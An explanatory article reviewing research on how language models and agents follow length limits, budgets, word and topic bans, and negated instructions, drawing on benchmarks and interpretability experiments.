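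*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test. It gave twenty models a packet of ten to twelve documents about a fictional military crisis and asked for a planning brief that "must not exceed 3,000 words". The prompt included a warning that a program would discard anything beyond that limit. Reasoning effort was medium or the provider's default.

| Model | Mean length in words | Briefs over 3,000 words |
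|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 17 of 30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 23 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

Across twenty models, 289 of 660 briefs exceeded the length limit. Seven models never exceeded it, and eleven did so more than half the time. General ability doesn't explain the difference. Claude Opus 5 wrote much better briefs than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 but stayed within the limit far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of one model, got almost the same quality score but differed completely in keeping to the limit.

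There is good evidence that stating the limit made GPT-6 Astra write shorter briefs. They averaged 7,084 words without the limit and 2,333 with it, and the longest written with it had 2,504. Astra stayed about a fifth under the limit, which protects against miscounting but leaves space unused. GPT-5.6 Luna's briefs were much closer to the limit, with some over and some under. A different way of counting words might bring some of Luna's longer briefs within the limit, but not those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose shortest had 4,326 words.

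The warning about discarded text may have made matters worse. Losing the excess text is a mild consequence, so a model could keep writing past the limit and leave the cutting to someone else. This is only a guess, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't test the prompt without the warning. Any prompt that attaches a consequence to a limit is worth testing both with and without the consequence.

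### Neighbouring numbers

A model that complies with "at most 600 words" should also comply with "at most 610", because every text that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second. Dong and colleagues tested this in a pilot experiment for IFEval++. They turned 48 IFEval prompts that contained a word limit into templates and filled each one with every combination of three relations ("at least", "at most" and "around") and 76 lengths, from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. This produced 10,944 prompts for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

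The pass rate fluctuated sharply as the number changed. Raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. Since the larger maximum is strictly easier to satisfy, these failures must come from what the model wrote. Of the three relations, "around" had the most erratic pass rate.

Some of the jumps in pass rate are probably due to chance. If each prompt got one answer and the true pass rate was 80%, sampling alone would typically make two neighbouring rates differ by up to about 8 percentage points. The result also comes from a single small model, but it supports the easy precaution of testing an instruction with the exact number it will contain and then with a few nearby numbers. A failure at 610 after a success at 600 suggests that the success was partly luck.

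### Why counting is hard

A model that answers directly can stop at the hundredth word only by keeping some running count as it chooses each token because, unlike a person, it has no draft to count back over. The count must be in words, although the model writes in tokens. The model also has to start concluding before it reaches the limit, so it needs to estimate how much text is still to come.

LIFEBench includes a test of how accurately models report the length of their answers. Each model had to end its answer with a word count. Models typically exceeded short limits and reported too few words, but fell short of long limits and reported too many. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction even when the length of its text was quite different. A note such as "(100 words)" under an answer is therefore no evidence that the model kept to the limit.

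In a simpler task, Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, showed five small models the word "apple" ten times in a row and asked how often it appeared. Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered 10. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and Llama-3.2 with 1 billion both answered 8, and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion answered 14. Each "apple" was exactly one token, so a mismatch between words and tokens can't explain the errors.

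A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces many numbers. Venkatesh fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, that predicts the length of the list of apples from those numbers. In the smallest Llama model, the probe recovered the count almost perfectly from the first layer onwards, including at the layer where the wrong answer took over. At that layer, one block of the network changed the leading candidate from 12 to 8 whether the list had 8, 9, 10, 12 or 15 words, so the block wasn't responding to the list's length.

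The cause of the error is less clear. When Venkatesh switched that block off, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words and 16 for lists of 12 and 15, and it never gave the right answer. The block is involved in the error, but switching it off isn't enough to produce a correct count. A successful probe shows that someone outside the model can extract the count, not that the model can use it. The probe was also fitted on only 13 prompts, and the task was to count words in the prompt, whereas a word limit requires counting while writing.

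Small changes to the question altered the result. The 3-billion-parameter Llama answered 14 to the original wording, 8 to two rewordings and the correct 10 to two others. It also answered 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples. This suggests writing instructions that ask for things that are easy to tell apart. "Three numbered points of one sentence each" gives the model visible markers to count, unlike "60 words".

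Training can make models better at following length limits. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded four small models for hitting a requested length and also taught them to count the words in their own outputs. The models' scores for following length instructions rose by about 21 points on average. The best comparison method, which used reinforcement learning without the counting lessons, came within 4.6 points of LARFT, so most of the gain came from rewarding the right length, though learning to count also helped.

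### Drafting and counting before answering

Reasoning lets a model draft its answer before giving it, which it otherwise cannot do. LIFEBench examined the reasoning text of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the model wrote a draft, counted its words, and revised it if the count was wrong. This takes a few lines for a 16-word answer, but for an 8,192-word answer the model would have to write the whole text in its reasoning, count it, and then copy it out at the same length.

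The benefit of reasoning varied between the models of that time. On exact lengths, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 55.4 to 61.3 and Qwen3-235B's from 52.1 to 57.7, left Qwen3-32B's unchanged at about 58, and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 48.4 to 44.0. Claude's score stayed at 58 for 16 words, where drafting is easiest, but rose from 34.4 to 46.7 for 4,096 words. Counting a draft can't explain that gain. Perhaps the reasoning helped the model plan how many sections to write and how long to make them.

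The 2026 models gained more consistently from reasoning. In the tests with token limits, it raised the exact-length score of GPT-5.4 from 37.4 to 47.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 34.1 to 51.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.5 to 53.2. But the two Claude models' average deviation from the target also grew, so reasoning must have produced some larger misses along with more near hits.

More reasoning doesn't help a model that doesn't treat the limit as binding. In *MA-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded 3,000 words in all 90 briefs it wrote at low, medium and high effort, and the briefs got longer on average with each increase in effort. GPT-6 Astra stayed within the limit at all three settings, including low effort, where it used almost no reasoning.

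An accurate count from outside the model helps a great deal. In a single attempt, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.9 on exact token lengths. *Length Value Model* reports that it scored 66.6 over eight calls when a program gave it the running count between segments of text. When a prompt told the model to print its own countdown, it scored only 28.8.

### Limits on what an agent does

An agent may also have a limit on money, attempts or time. Software can count all of these exactly, so an agent that is given the figure doesn't need to estimate what it has used. It still has to judge whether what is left is enough, and act on that judgement.

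An instruction such as "stop if you can't finish within $5" requires an agent to estimate how much more it will need to spend, and agents do this poorly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier agents predict, at each step of a task, the least and the most they would still need to spend, and warn the user when they were unlikely to finish within the budget. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that would probably fail. Stronger agents weren't reliably better, as the correlation between task performance and budget awareness was only about 0.35.

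Training a model for correct answers doesn't teach it to stay within a token budget. *Engagement Process* (2026) gave versions of Qwen3-8B mathematics problems with a stated token budget and a sentence about urgency. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a version trained only for correctness solved 78.6% of the problems, but only 28.4% within the budget. Another version, rewarded only for correct answers within the budget, solved 73.3% within it. The model could therefore work within the limit, but the instruction alone didn't make it do so.

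Time is harder to track than tokens because nothing in the text shows how many seconds have passed. In *Timely Machine* (2026), models such as Qwen3-8B failed to adapt when they had only three-quarters of the usual time. A model of the same size that had learned to check a timing tool finished more tasks before the deadline. Another model, with 14 billion parameters, had access to the tool but almost completely ignored the instruction to use it. *AgentTime* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that agents keep failing even when they receive timestamps.

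*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compares two ways of stating the same limit. Pairs of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. Some were told the total only once, at the start, while others also saw the remaining time at every turn. Those who saw the remaining time did better, which suggests that agents have trouble keeping track of time themselves. The study ran further versions to find out why, including one that repeated only the original total, to test whether a reminder of the deadline was enough to help.

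There are also two ways to state a spending cap. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses prompts that state either how many tool calls remain or the price of a call, the total budget and the number of calls so far. Suppose the budget is $10,000, each call costs $50 and the agent has made 120 calls. The agent then has (10,000 − 50 × 120) / 50 = 80 calls left. Both prompts set the same limit, but the second makes the agent do this arithmetic before every decision. The program that runs the agent can do it without error.

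Experiments that compare agents told their budget with agents not told it need a placebo sentence in the prompt, and most don't have one. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) varied whether software enforced a budget on coding agents and whether the prompt disclosed it. In one condition, the prompt contained an unrelated sentence as a placebo. Adding any sentence changed the results. Without a placebo, an experiment may therefore attribute to the budget an effect that an unrelated sentence would also have had.

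The same paper observes that agents in evaluations routinely run into their caps. The limit holds in such cases because software ends the run, which may leave the task half done. With payments there is a further difficulty, since nobody can trim an overspend as they would trim an overlong notice. If the shop allows at most $1,000 in refunds a day and has already paid $950, an agent that checks only whether the total is still below $1,000 will approve another $80 and break the rule. The instruction has to include the next payment:

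allowed = amount refunded today + this refund ≤ $1,000

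## Forbidding a word or topic

Suppose the shop's lawyers don't want the word "guarantee" in refund notices. The instruction "Do not use the word 'guarantee'" involves no counting and has no exceptions, and a program can check it with a text search. Models still break rules like this, and the risk depends heavily on how likely they would be to use the word without the rule.

### Semantic pressure

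*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied such bans in one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test has 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___". Another model answered each prompt without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word. Qwen was then told to "answer with exactly one English word", first without a ban and then with an added sentence such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt under the ban, for a total of 40,000.

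Semantic pressure, written P₀, is the probability that the model's answer starts with the word when nothing forbids it. It adds up the different ways v of writing the word, such as with or without a capital:

P₀ = Σᵥ P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

The second factor leaves out longer words, so "Paris" counts and "Parisian" doesn't.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
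|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to all the answers:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

For a word with a baseline probability of 0.1, the exponent is 2.95 − 0.276 = 2.674, and the model produces the word about 6% of the time despite the ban. For a word with a baseline probability of 0.9, the exponent is 0.466, and the model produces it about 39% of the time. The ban therefore reduces the use of likely words the most, here from 90% to 39%, but the model also violates the ban most often with those words.

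The curve describes averages, and prompts with the same pressure had very different violation rates, so it can't replace a test with the actual word. The task is also harder than following most real bans, because the forbidden word is the right answer and the model has room for only one word. A model writing a refund notice, by contrast, could write "we expect" instead of "we guarantee".

### From the ban to the answer

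Rana had the model always choose the most probable next token, and counted a prompt as a failure if the answer contained the forbidden word. This happened on 624 of the 2,500 prompts. P₀ − P₁ measures how far the ban suppressed the word, where P₀ is the word's probability without the ban and P₁ is its probability with it.

On prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, where the word was likely, the ban lowered its probability by about 0.56 on average. The average drop was 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures, though some of that gap is automatic, since a failure requires P₁ to be high. On prompts with a pressure below 0.2, where the word was already unlikely, the ban lowered its probability by an average of 0.02 in the 942 successes and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 failures, so the average across all these prompts hardly changed.

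To see where successes and failures separate, Rana used a technique called the logit lens, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped after a given layer. Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word has almost no probability in any group. It rises in the last six layers. On high-pressure prompts without the ban, it ends at 0.94 in the failures and 0.93 in the successes, so the two groups look alike. With the ban, it ends at 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. (These figures track only the word's first token, so they differ somewhat from the suppression figures.)

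In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. When a word was forbidden, the last layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 to the word's raw score in high-pressure failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in the failures and 1.2 in the successes. Both parts contributed to the failures, but the feed-forward difference was much larger, at 2.7 compared with 0.4.

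Rana then tested causation by activation patching on 250 prompts, half of them failures. The test ran the model with the ban but, after one chosen layer, replaced its internal state at the answer position with the state from the run without the ban. Replacing the state after any of layers 0 to 17 changed nothing. In successes, replacing it after layers 18 to 25 raised the word's probability by at most 0.07, apparently because later layers could still use the ban in the prompt to suppress the word. Replacing it after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, which suggests that much of the suppression happens at the very end. In failures, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had been making the word more likely.

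Two features of the patching test limit what it can prove. Layer 27 is the last layer, so patching there reproduces the answer without the ban, and the rise of 0.38 that Rana reports for that layer in successes only measures the suppression again. The sample was also balanced across the five levels of pressure, so high-pressure prompts account for only about a fifth of the failures in the test, compared with 70% of all failures. The test therefore underrepresents the typical failure, in which the ban suppresses a likely word too little, and overrepresents low-pressure prompts, where the ban tends to backfire.

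### How much priming explains

When a model uses a word it was told to avoid, the popular explanation is priming, meaning that naming the word made the model more likely to say it. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to apply it to language models.

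If priming explained Rana's failures, the ban should have raised the word's probability. It did so in 27% of the failures. In another 40%, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out, and in the remaining 33% it made little difference. The ban also raised the probability in 13% of the successes. Successes were three times as common as failures, so the probability rose in about 240 successes and 170 failures, which means the model usually avoided the word even when the ban made it more likely.

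A second supposed sign of priming, that the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not", was about as common in successes (93%) as in failures (90%). The first version of Rana's paper didn't make that comparison. Figures quoted from that version are unreliable because it had errors in the pressure measure and the patching code. Rana reran every experiment for the current version.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report stronger support for priming. They gave nine open models a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and up to 1,024 tokens of further text, then measured the word's probability. In most models, the word was more probable soon after the ban than after the longest texts. But any recent mention of a word could have that effect, and the experiment did not test naming the word without forbidding it. Several models,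 such as GPT-2 Small, were never trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent model, showed little or no rebound.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts that banned a concept with prompts that asked for it. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, information about the concept remained detectable in the internal state after a ban, but less strongly than after a request. A model has to represent a word in some form to avoid it, so this trace isn't evidence that the ban backfired.

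### Longer answers and newer models

The closest test of word bans in ordinary text uses the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 194 Italian cards and a limit of 30 words per description. The prompt banned the listed words and any word that shared a root with one of them.

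| Model | Forbidden word used, no ban | Forbidden word used, with ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.1% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 55.2% | 16.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 45.9% | 1.0% |

Listing the forbidden words in the prompt clearly worked here, even though the models used them in about half their descriptions when nothing forbade them. Gemma is smaller than Rana's model, so size can't explain its better result. The more likely reason is that a description can make the same point in other words. Reasoning seems to have helped gpt-oss-20b a lot, but those runs also used a setting that penalizes repeated tokens. If the penalty applied to tokens from the prompt, it would have directly discouraged the model from using the listed words.

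Related words were harder to avoid than the listed words. Gemma used a related word but no listed word in 4.6% of descriptions, and gpt-oss-20b without reasoning did so in 8.7%. People had the same trouble, following the full rule in 82% of descriptions when they spoke spontaneously and 97.5% when they had time to think.

Complying with the ban made Gemma's descriptions less informative. When Gemma guessed the words from its own descriptions, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses 24.7% of the time without the ban and 11.3% with it. Some loss is unavoidable, since the forbidden words are the best clues.

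No comparable measurement of single-word bans covers the largest current models. Bans on habitual output, such as em dashes, suggest that training matters as much as wording. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT used to ignore a standing request to avoid em dashes, until Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in November 2025 that it would now comply. Users' instructions hadn't changed. Rana's curve therefore shouldn't be used to predict failure rates in other models, though the advice to test a ban where the model is most likely to break it probably applies to them too.

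### Banning a topic

A model can break a topic ban without using any word in the ban, because a topic has no fixed list of words. Someone also has to decide how the model should respond when a customer asks about the topic directly.

In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for eight imaginary organizations, such as a carmaker whose assistant must not mention other manufacturers. On requests that plainly fell under a ban, seven models, most of them from 2025, responded correctly only 13% (GPT-5) to 40% (Gemma-3-27B) of the time. The scoring counts only explicit refusals as correct, so an assistant that answers a question about a rival by describing its own company's cars fails even though it kept the ban. Strict scoring can't fully explain the low scores, though. When Choi and colleagues read failed responses to a harder set of disguised requests, most did provide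 the forbidden content, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 often provided it right after refusing.

Firmer wording didn't help. Telling the models to "immediately refuse to answer" changed scores on plain requests by at most about two points, and four of the five models tested did slightly worse. Adding examples of requests with suitable responses raised scores by 5 to 7 points for four of the five models.

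Newer models look much better under a different kind of scoring. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) specifies what the response to each request must provide and what it must avoid, without always requiring a refusal. When only one rule applied, the five models in this comparison made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of requests. The contrast with COMPASS reflects both the newer models and the different scoring, and their effects can't be separated.

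Error rates rose to between 15.9% (GPT-5.5) and 49% when one request involved several rules. For example, a customer might ask which of a company's products suits their illness when the assistant may describe products but must not give personal medical advice. A response could fail by giving the advice or by withholding the product information, so the error rates include more than violations of the ban. Of 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one rule. A topic ban that passes a test of direct questions therefore still needs testing on questions that mix the topic with something allowed.

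Some operators state what the assistant is for instead of listing forbidden topics, but every model tested in *OffTopicEval* (2025) was unreliable at refusing requests outside its stated purpose. Adding text to the prompt that directed the model back to the request or to its system prompt helped substantially.

### Naming, describing or replacing

The shop could name the forbidden word, describe what it wants to prevent, or state what to write instead. These three approaches are rarely equivalent, as four possible sentences show.

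| Wording | Your refund is guaranteed by Friday. | Your refund will arrive by Friday without fail. | You should have your refund by Friday. | The guarantee on your shoes has expired. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use the word "guarantee". | unclear | allowed | allowed | not allowed |
| Do not promise that a refund will arrive by a certain date. | not allowed | not allowed | allowed | allowed |
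| Give refund dates only in the form "We expect your refund by" and the date. | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed | allowed |

If the lawyers object to promises, banning the word misstates their rule, and better compliance with the ban wouldn't help. If they object to the word itself, only the word ban expresses that, and it should specify whether "guaranteed" is also banned.

Rana suggests describing the forbidden item to avoid priming, for example with "Do not mention any cities" in place of "Do not say Paris", but didn't test this. That wording also bans every other city. Ramnauth and Scassellati come closest to a test. With Llama-3.1-8B, they compared "Do not mention white bear" with "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Neither kind of ban produced any explicit mentions, compared with 10% of outputs when the prompt said nothing about the concept,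 and both left the text equally close to the banned topic in meaning. So describing the concept had no visible advantage. The zeros are weak evidence, however, because they excluded outputs that named the concept from their analyses of suppression, and if they also did so for this count, it could only be zero.

The usual advice is to state first what the model should do instead. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends using targets for quality and keeping prohibitions for hard boundaries, such as not exposing private data. Its example replaces "Do not make the answer verbose" with an instruction to write three bullets of under twenty words each. The new instruction is easier to check, but only because it sets a limit that the original didn't contain.

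Experimental support for replacements is mixed. Castricato and colleagues told chatbots to avoid one topic and discuss a related one instead, in conversations designed to draw out the forbidden topic. GPT-4's mentions of it fell from 33% to 13%, while those of the 7-billion-parameter OpenHermes rose from 33% to 36%. The ban failed on the weaker model even with a replacement, but every ban came with one, so the experiment can't show how much the replacements contributed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), telling a model not to reveal an answer tied its reasoning more closely to that answer. Giving it a structure to follow worked better, but a structure provides much more guidance than a short replacement phrase.

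The most direct comparison on recent models comes from *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which added a rule about code comments to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. One version told the agent to "Add the comment" to every function it added or changed, and the other told it to "Never add or modify" a function without the comment. Both wordings allow the same code. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 71.6% of sessions with the first and 17.3% with the second. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that could be chance. The study tested only one wording of each style, and "never … without" is a double negative, so the result may not apply to a simple "never". Zhan and colleagues also found, for exact word counts, that moving the target to the end of a positive instruction did almost as much damage as wording it with "avoid".

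When the word itself is forbidden, the best-supported choice is to name it, say which related forms are also forbidden, and offer a substitute if one exists. The Taboo results show that naming the word can work well, and a substitute gives the model another way to say the same thing. If even one use of the word would be serious, the shop should also search each notice for it before sending.

An operator who wants to forbid a word may have to forbid related words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the ban that OpenAI put in the system prompt of its coding app for GPT-5.5. The ban lists six creatures and "other animals or creatures", but permits them all when "absolutely and unambiguously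 relevant to the user's query". The list gives the model clear cases, and the general phrase covers substitutes such as elves. A text search can find mentions of goblins, but someone still has to judge whether they were relevant to the user's query.

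## How models read "not"

Every prohibition depends on the model registering that a sentence is negated. Researchers have mostly studied this with questions and unfinished sentences, because it is easy to add a "not" to those and see whether the answer changes. We can learn a lot from their results about how models process "not", but less about whether a model will obey a ban.

### Early tests

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave BERT, an early language model trained to fill in blanks, a cloze test of 72 short sentences, each with a missing word. In affirmative sentences such as "A robin is a ___", BERT always gave the true ending ("bird") a higher probability than the false one ("tree"). It still preferred "bird" for "A robin is not a ___", and it preferred the false ending in every other negated sentence too.

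The sentences came from a 1983 experiment on people, whose brain responses 0.4 seconds after the last word were just as insensitive to the "not". BERT did much better on negated sentences that someone might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". The smaller version preferred the true ending for 87.5% of them, and the larger version for all of them. There were only a few of these sentences, and Ettinger suspected that BERT did better only because similar statements were more common in its training data. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) describes a similar result from a 2020 study by Kassner and Schütze, in which BERT completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog".

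Making models larger did not solve the problem by itself. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) used prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured how often a model's top guesses were wrong completions such as "painkiller", weighting each guess by its probability. The error was 8.3% for GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and 17.2% for GPT-3, with 175 billion. In a family of smaller models, the smallest did best. A larger model has probably memorised the association between ibuprofen and painkillers more firmly, so it is more likely to answer "painkiller" despite the "not".

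InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored slightly lower still on this test, at 19.5%. But it was far better at most tasks that asked for a judgement. One dataset asked whether one sentence followed from another after a "not" had changed one or both, and InstructGPT's accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 26.7% for GPT-3. Telling it that the question required reasoning about negation raised this to 67.3%. Truong and colleagues caution that InstructGPT's training may have included similar tasks.

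### Repeating the original answer

Recent models still make the old mistake when asked directly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 105,048 examples by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions about facts, logic puzzles and images. For each question a model had answered correctly, they checked whether it answered the negated version differently. For example, a model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should give any other answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

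The eight models repeated the original answer in 37% (Gemma 3 27B) to 71% (Llama 3.1 8B) of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 39.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

When a model repeats the original answer to a negated question, the reason can't only be that it took the "not" for a typing error. A helpful reader might make that assumption, since hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain. But each model had common answers that it gave to many negated questions, and it was more likely to repeat the original answer when that was also a common answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53.2% of the time when the original and common answers differed and 34.2% when they were the same. We wouldn't expect this difference if the model had simply treated the "not" as a mistake.

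Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside Gemma 3 12B. Each layer has several attention heads, which draw on different tokens, and a feed-forward network with thousands of units called neurons. Using activation patching, the state-swapping method that Rana used on word bans, they found that the effect of "not" first reaches the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of") in layers 8 to 11. In layers 22 to 25, it passes from those words to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and very little reaches that token directly from "not".

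At the last token, the "not" shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question is. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift therefore seems to be a general signal that the question is negated, and later layers must produce the new answer. In a prompt about the capital of Spain, for example, some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the recall of Madrid, while others attend more to "the capital of", which supports city names in general. Certain neurons then raise the scores of particular cities, such as Paris.

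Those neurons favour similar candidates whichever answer has to be excluded. The model weakens Madrid, strengthens those candidates and gives whichever answer comes out ahead, rather than looking up Madrid to rule it out. It goes wrong when Madrid has strong support or is one of those candidates. This account fits another benchmark result, that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

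When the model failed, the same changes occurred but were too small. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Doubling the selected neurons' response to the "not" changed 41.4% of the failed answers. Removing what the selected heads contributed from words like "Spain" changed only 5.1% of them.

Training can enlarge the response. For each negated question, Yoon and colleagues calculated target scores for the first token of the answer:

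target = score without "not" + β × (score with "not" − score without "not")

Suppose adding "not" reduces Madrid's lead over Paris from 4 points to 1, a drop of 3. If the training requires Paris to lead by 2, β must be 2, because 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The required lead grows with the model's original confidence, so the training pushes hardest on the answers the model would otherwise repeat most.

After training on one of the benchmark's six sources, Gemma 3 12B changed the answer on 96.6% of the questions from that source that it had not trained on, up from 58.1%, and on 85.0% of questions from the other five, up from 46.9%. Its average score on four general tests barely changed. Ordinary training on example answers produced similar overall rates, but the model learned to rely on a few stock replacements. When the original answer was the usual replacement, the model changed it only 18.8% of the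 time, down from 34.2% before training.

### Reacting without changing the answer

A repeated answer can look as if the model skipped the "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, show that this is usually wrong. They gave six open models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a", and compared the scores of two possible endings. With "bird" and "dog" as the endings, the two measures they used would be:

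accurate: after "cannot fly", dog scores higher than bird

sensitive: dog − bird is greater after "cannot fly" than after "can fly"

If "bird" leads by 5 points after "can fly" and by 1 point after "cannot fly", the model is sensitive to the negation but still gives the wrong answer.

The models often responded to the negation but still got the sentence wrong. They were accurate on 92% to 97% of the sentences without negation and 45% to 58% of those with it, yet they were sensitive to the negation in 95% to 98% of pairs. Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, since any movement in the right direction counts, however small. But a model unaffected by the negation could not pass it so consistently.

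The cause lay partly in the later layers, where some attention heads promote words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". When Zhou and colleagues stopped attention in those layers from bringing in information from the rest of the sentence, accuracy on negated sentences rose to 64–69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the starting layer was chosen to maximize each model's accuracy on the same sentences. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so these word associations explain only part of the problem.

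The two studies disagree about how a model reaches a correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers mostly build a meaning for the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" directly promotes "solid", while suppressing "gas" plays a smaller part. Yoon and colleagues found that the model suppresses the negated answer and combines this with a preference for answers it favours in general. The difference may come from the sentences each study used. "Not gas" leaves a few obvious alternatives that a model can learn as a meaning, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world. Many practical prohibitions are more like the second case. For example, a ban on mentioning competitors leaves open what to say instead.

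On either account, the "not" affects the computation, but the answer goes wrong when an older association is stronger. Rana saw something similar with forbidden words. Banning a word often lowered its probability, but not enough to keep it out of the output.

### "Not" and negative prefixes

English can also negate with a prefix, as in "incorrect" or "unavailable". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested whether 29 models handle such a prefix differently from "not". For example, they told the models that Savir must be at a party, then asked whether it was "incorrect" that he would probably be there, or whether it was "not correct". The right answer to both questions is "no". They turned reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, in the models that allowed this.

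Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The gap was much larger for some of the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%. Four small models did slightly better with "not".

Sonnet's accuracy of 17.5% is far worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so it must have consistently read the question in a way that the scoring counted as wrong. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that he will probably be there?" can be a rhetorical question that expects the answer "yes". Under that reading, 82.5% of Sonnet's answers were right. Many people would probably read the question the same way, but the experiment had no human participants to compare with. The rhetorical reading doesn't explain all the results, since accuracy on "Is it not probable that" was about the same as on most of the questions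 with negative adjectives.

The result matters more for questions put to a model judge than for statements. "Is it not true that this notice meets the limit?" is a bad question for a judge because it can be mistaken for a rhetorical question, which "Does this notice exceed ten words?" avoids. A statement can't be mistaken for a rhetorical question, so the result doesn't show that "ineligible" works better than "not eligible" in "Gift cards are not eligible for automatic refunds".

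Replacing "not" with a prefix can also change the meaning. A customer who is not happy with a purchase may be indifferent, so a rule that offers a discount to "unhappy" customers covers fewer people than one for customers who are "not happy". "Invalid" and "not valid" are much closer in meaning, because a coupon is normally either valid or not.

### Commands to robots

The most dramatic failures come from tests of robots given instructions. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written command into robot movements. They first trained it on household tasks with ordinary positive commands, then gave it commands that ruled something out, such as to put any food except the chips on a plate. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the task without violating the exclusion. A physical robot arm made 50 attempts at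 each kind of command in five tasks.

| Task | Positive command | Negated command | Negated command after new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 46 | 9 | 40 |
| Laundry | 46 | 4 | 47 |
| Storage | 45 | 1 | 50 |
| Cooking | 49 | 0 | 48 |
| Dining | 43 | 17 | 37 |
| Total of 250 | 229 | 31 | 222 |

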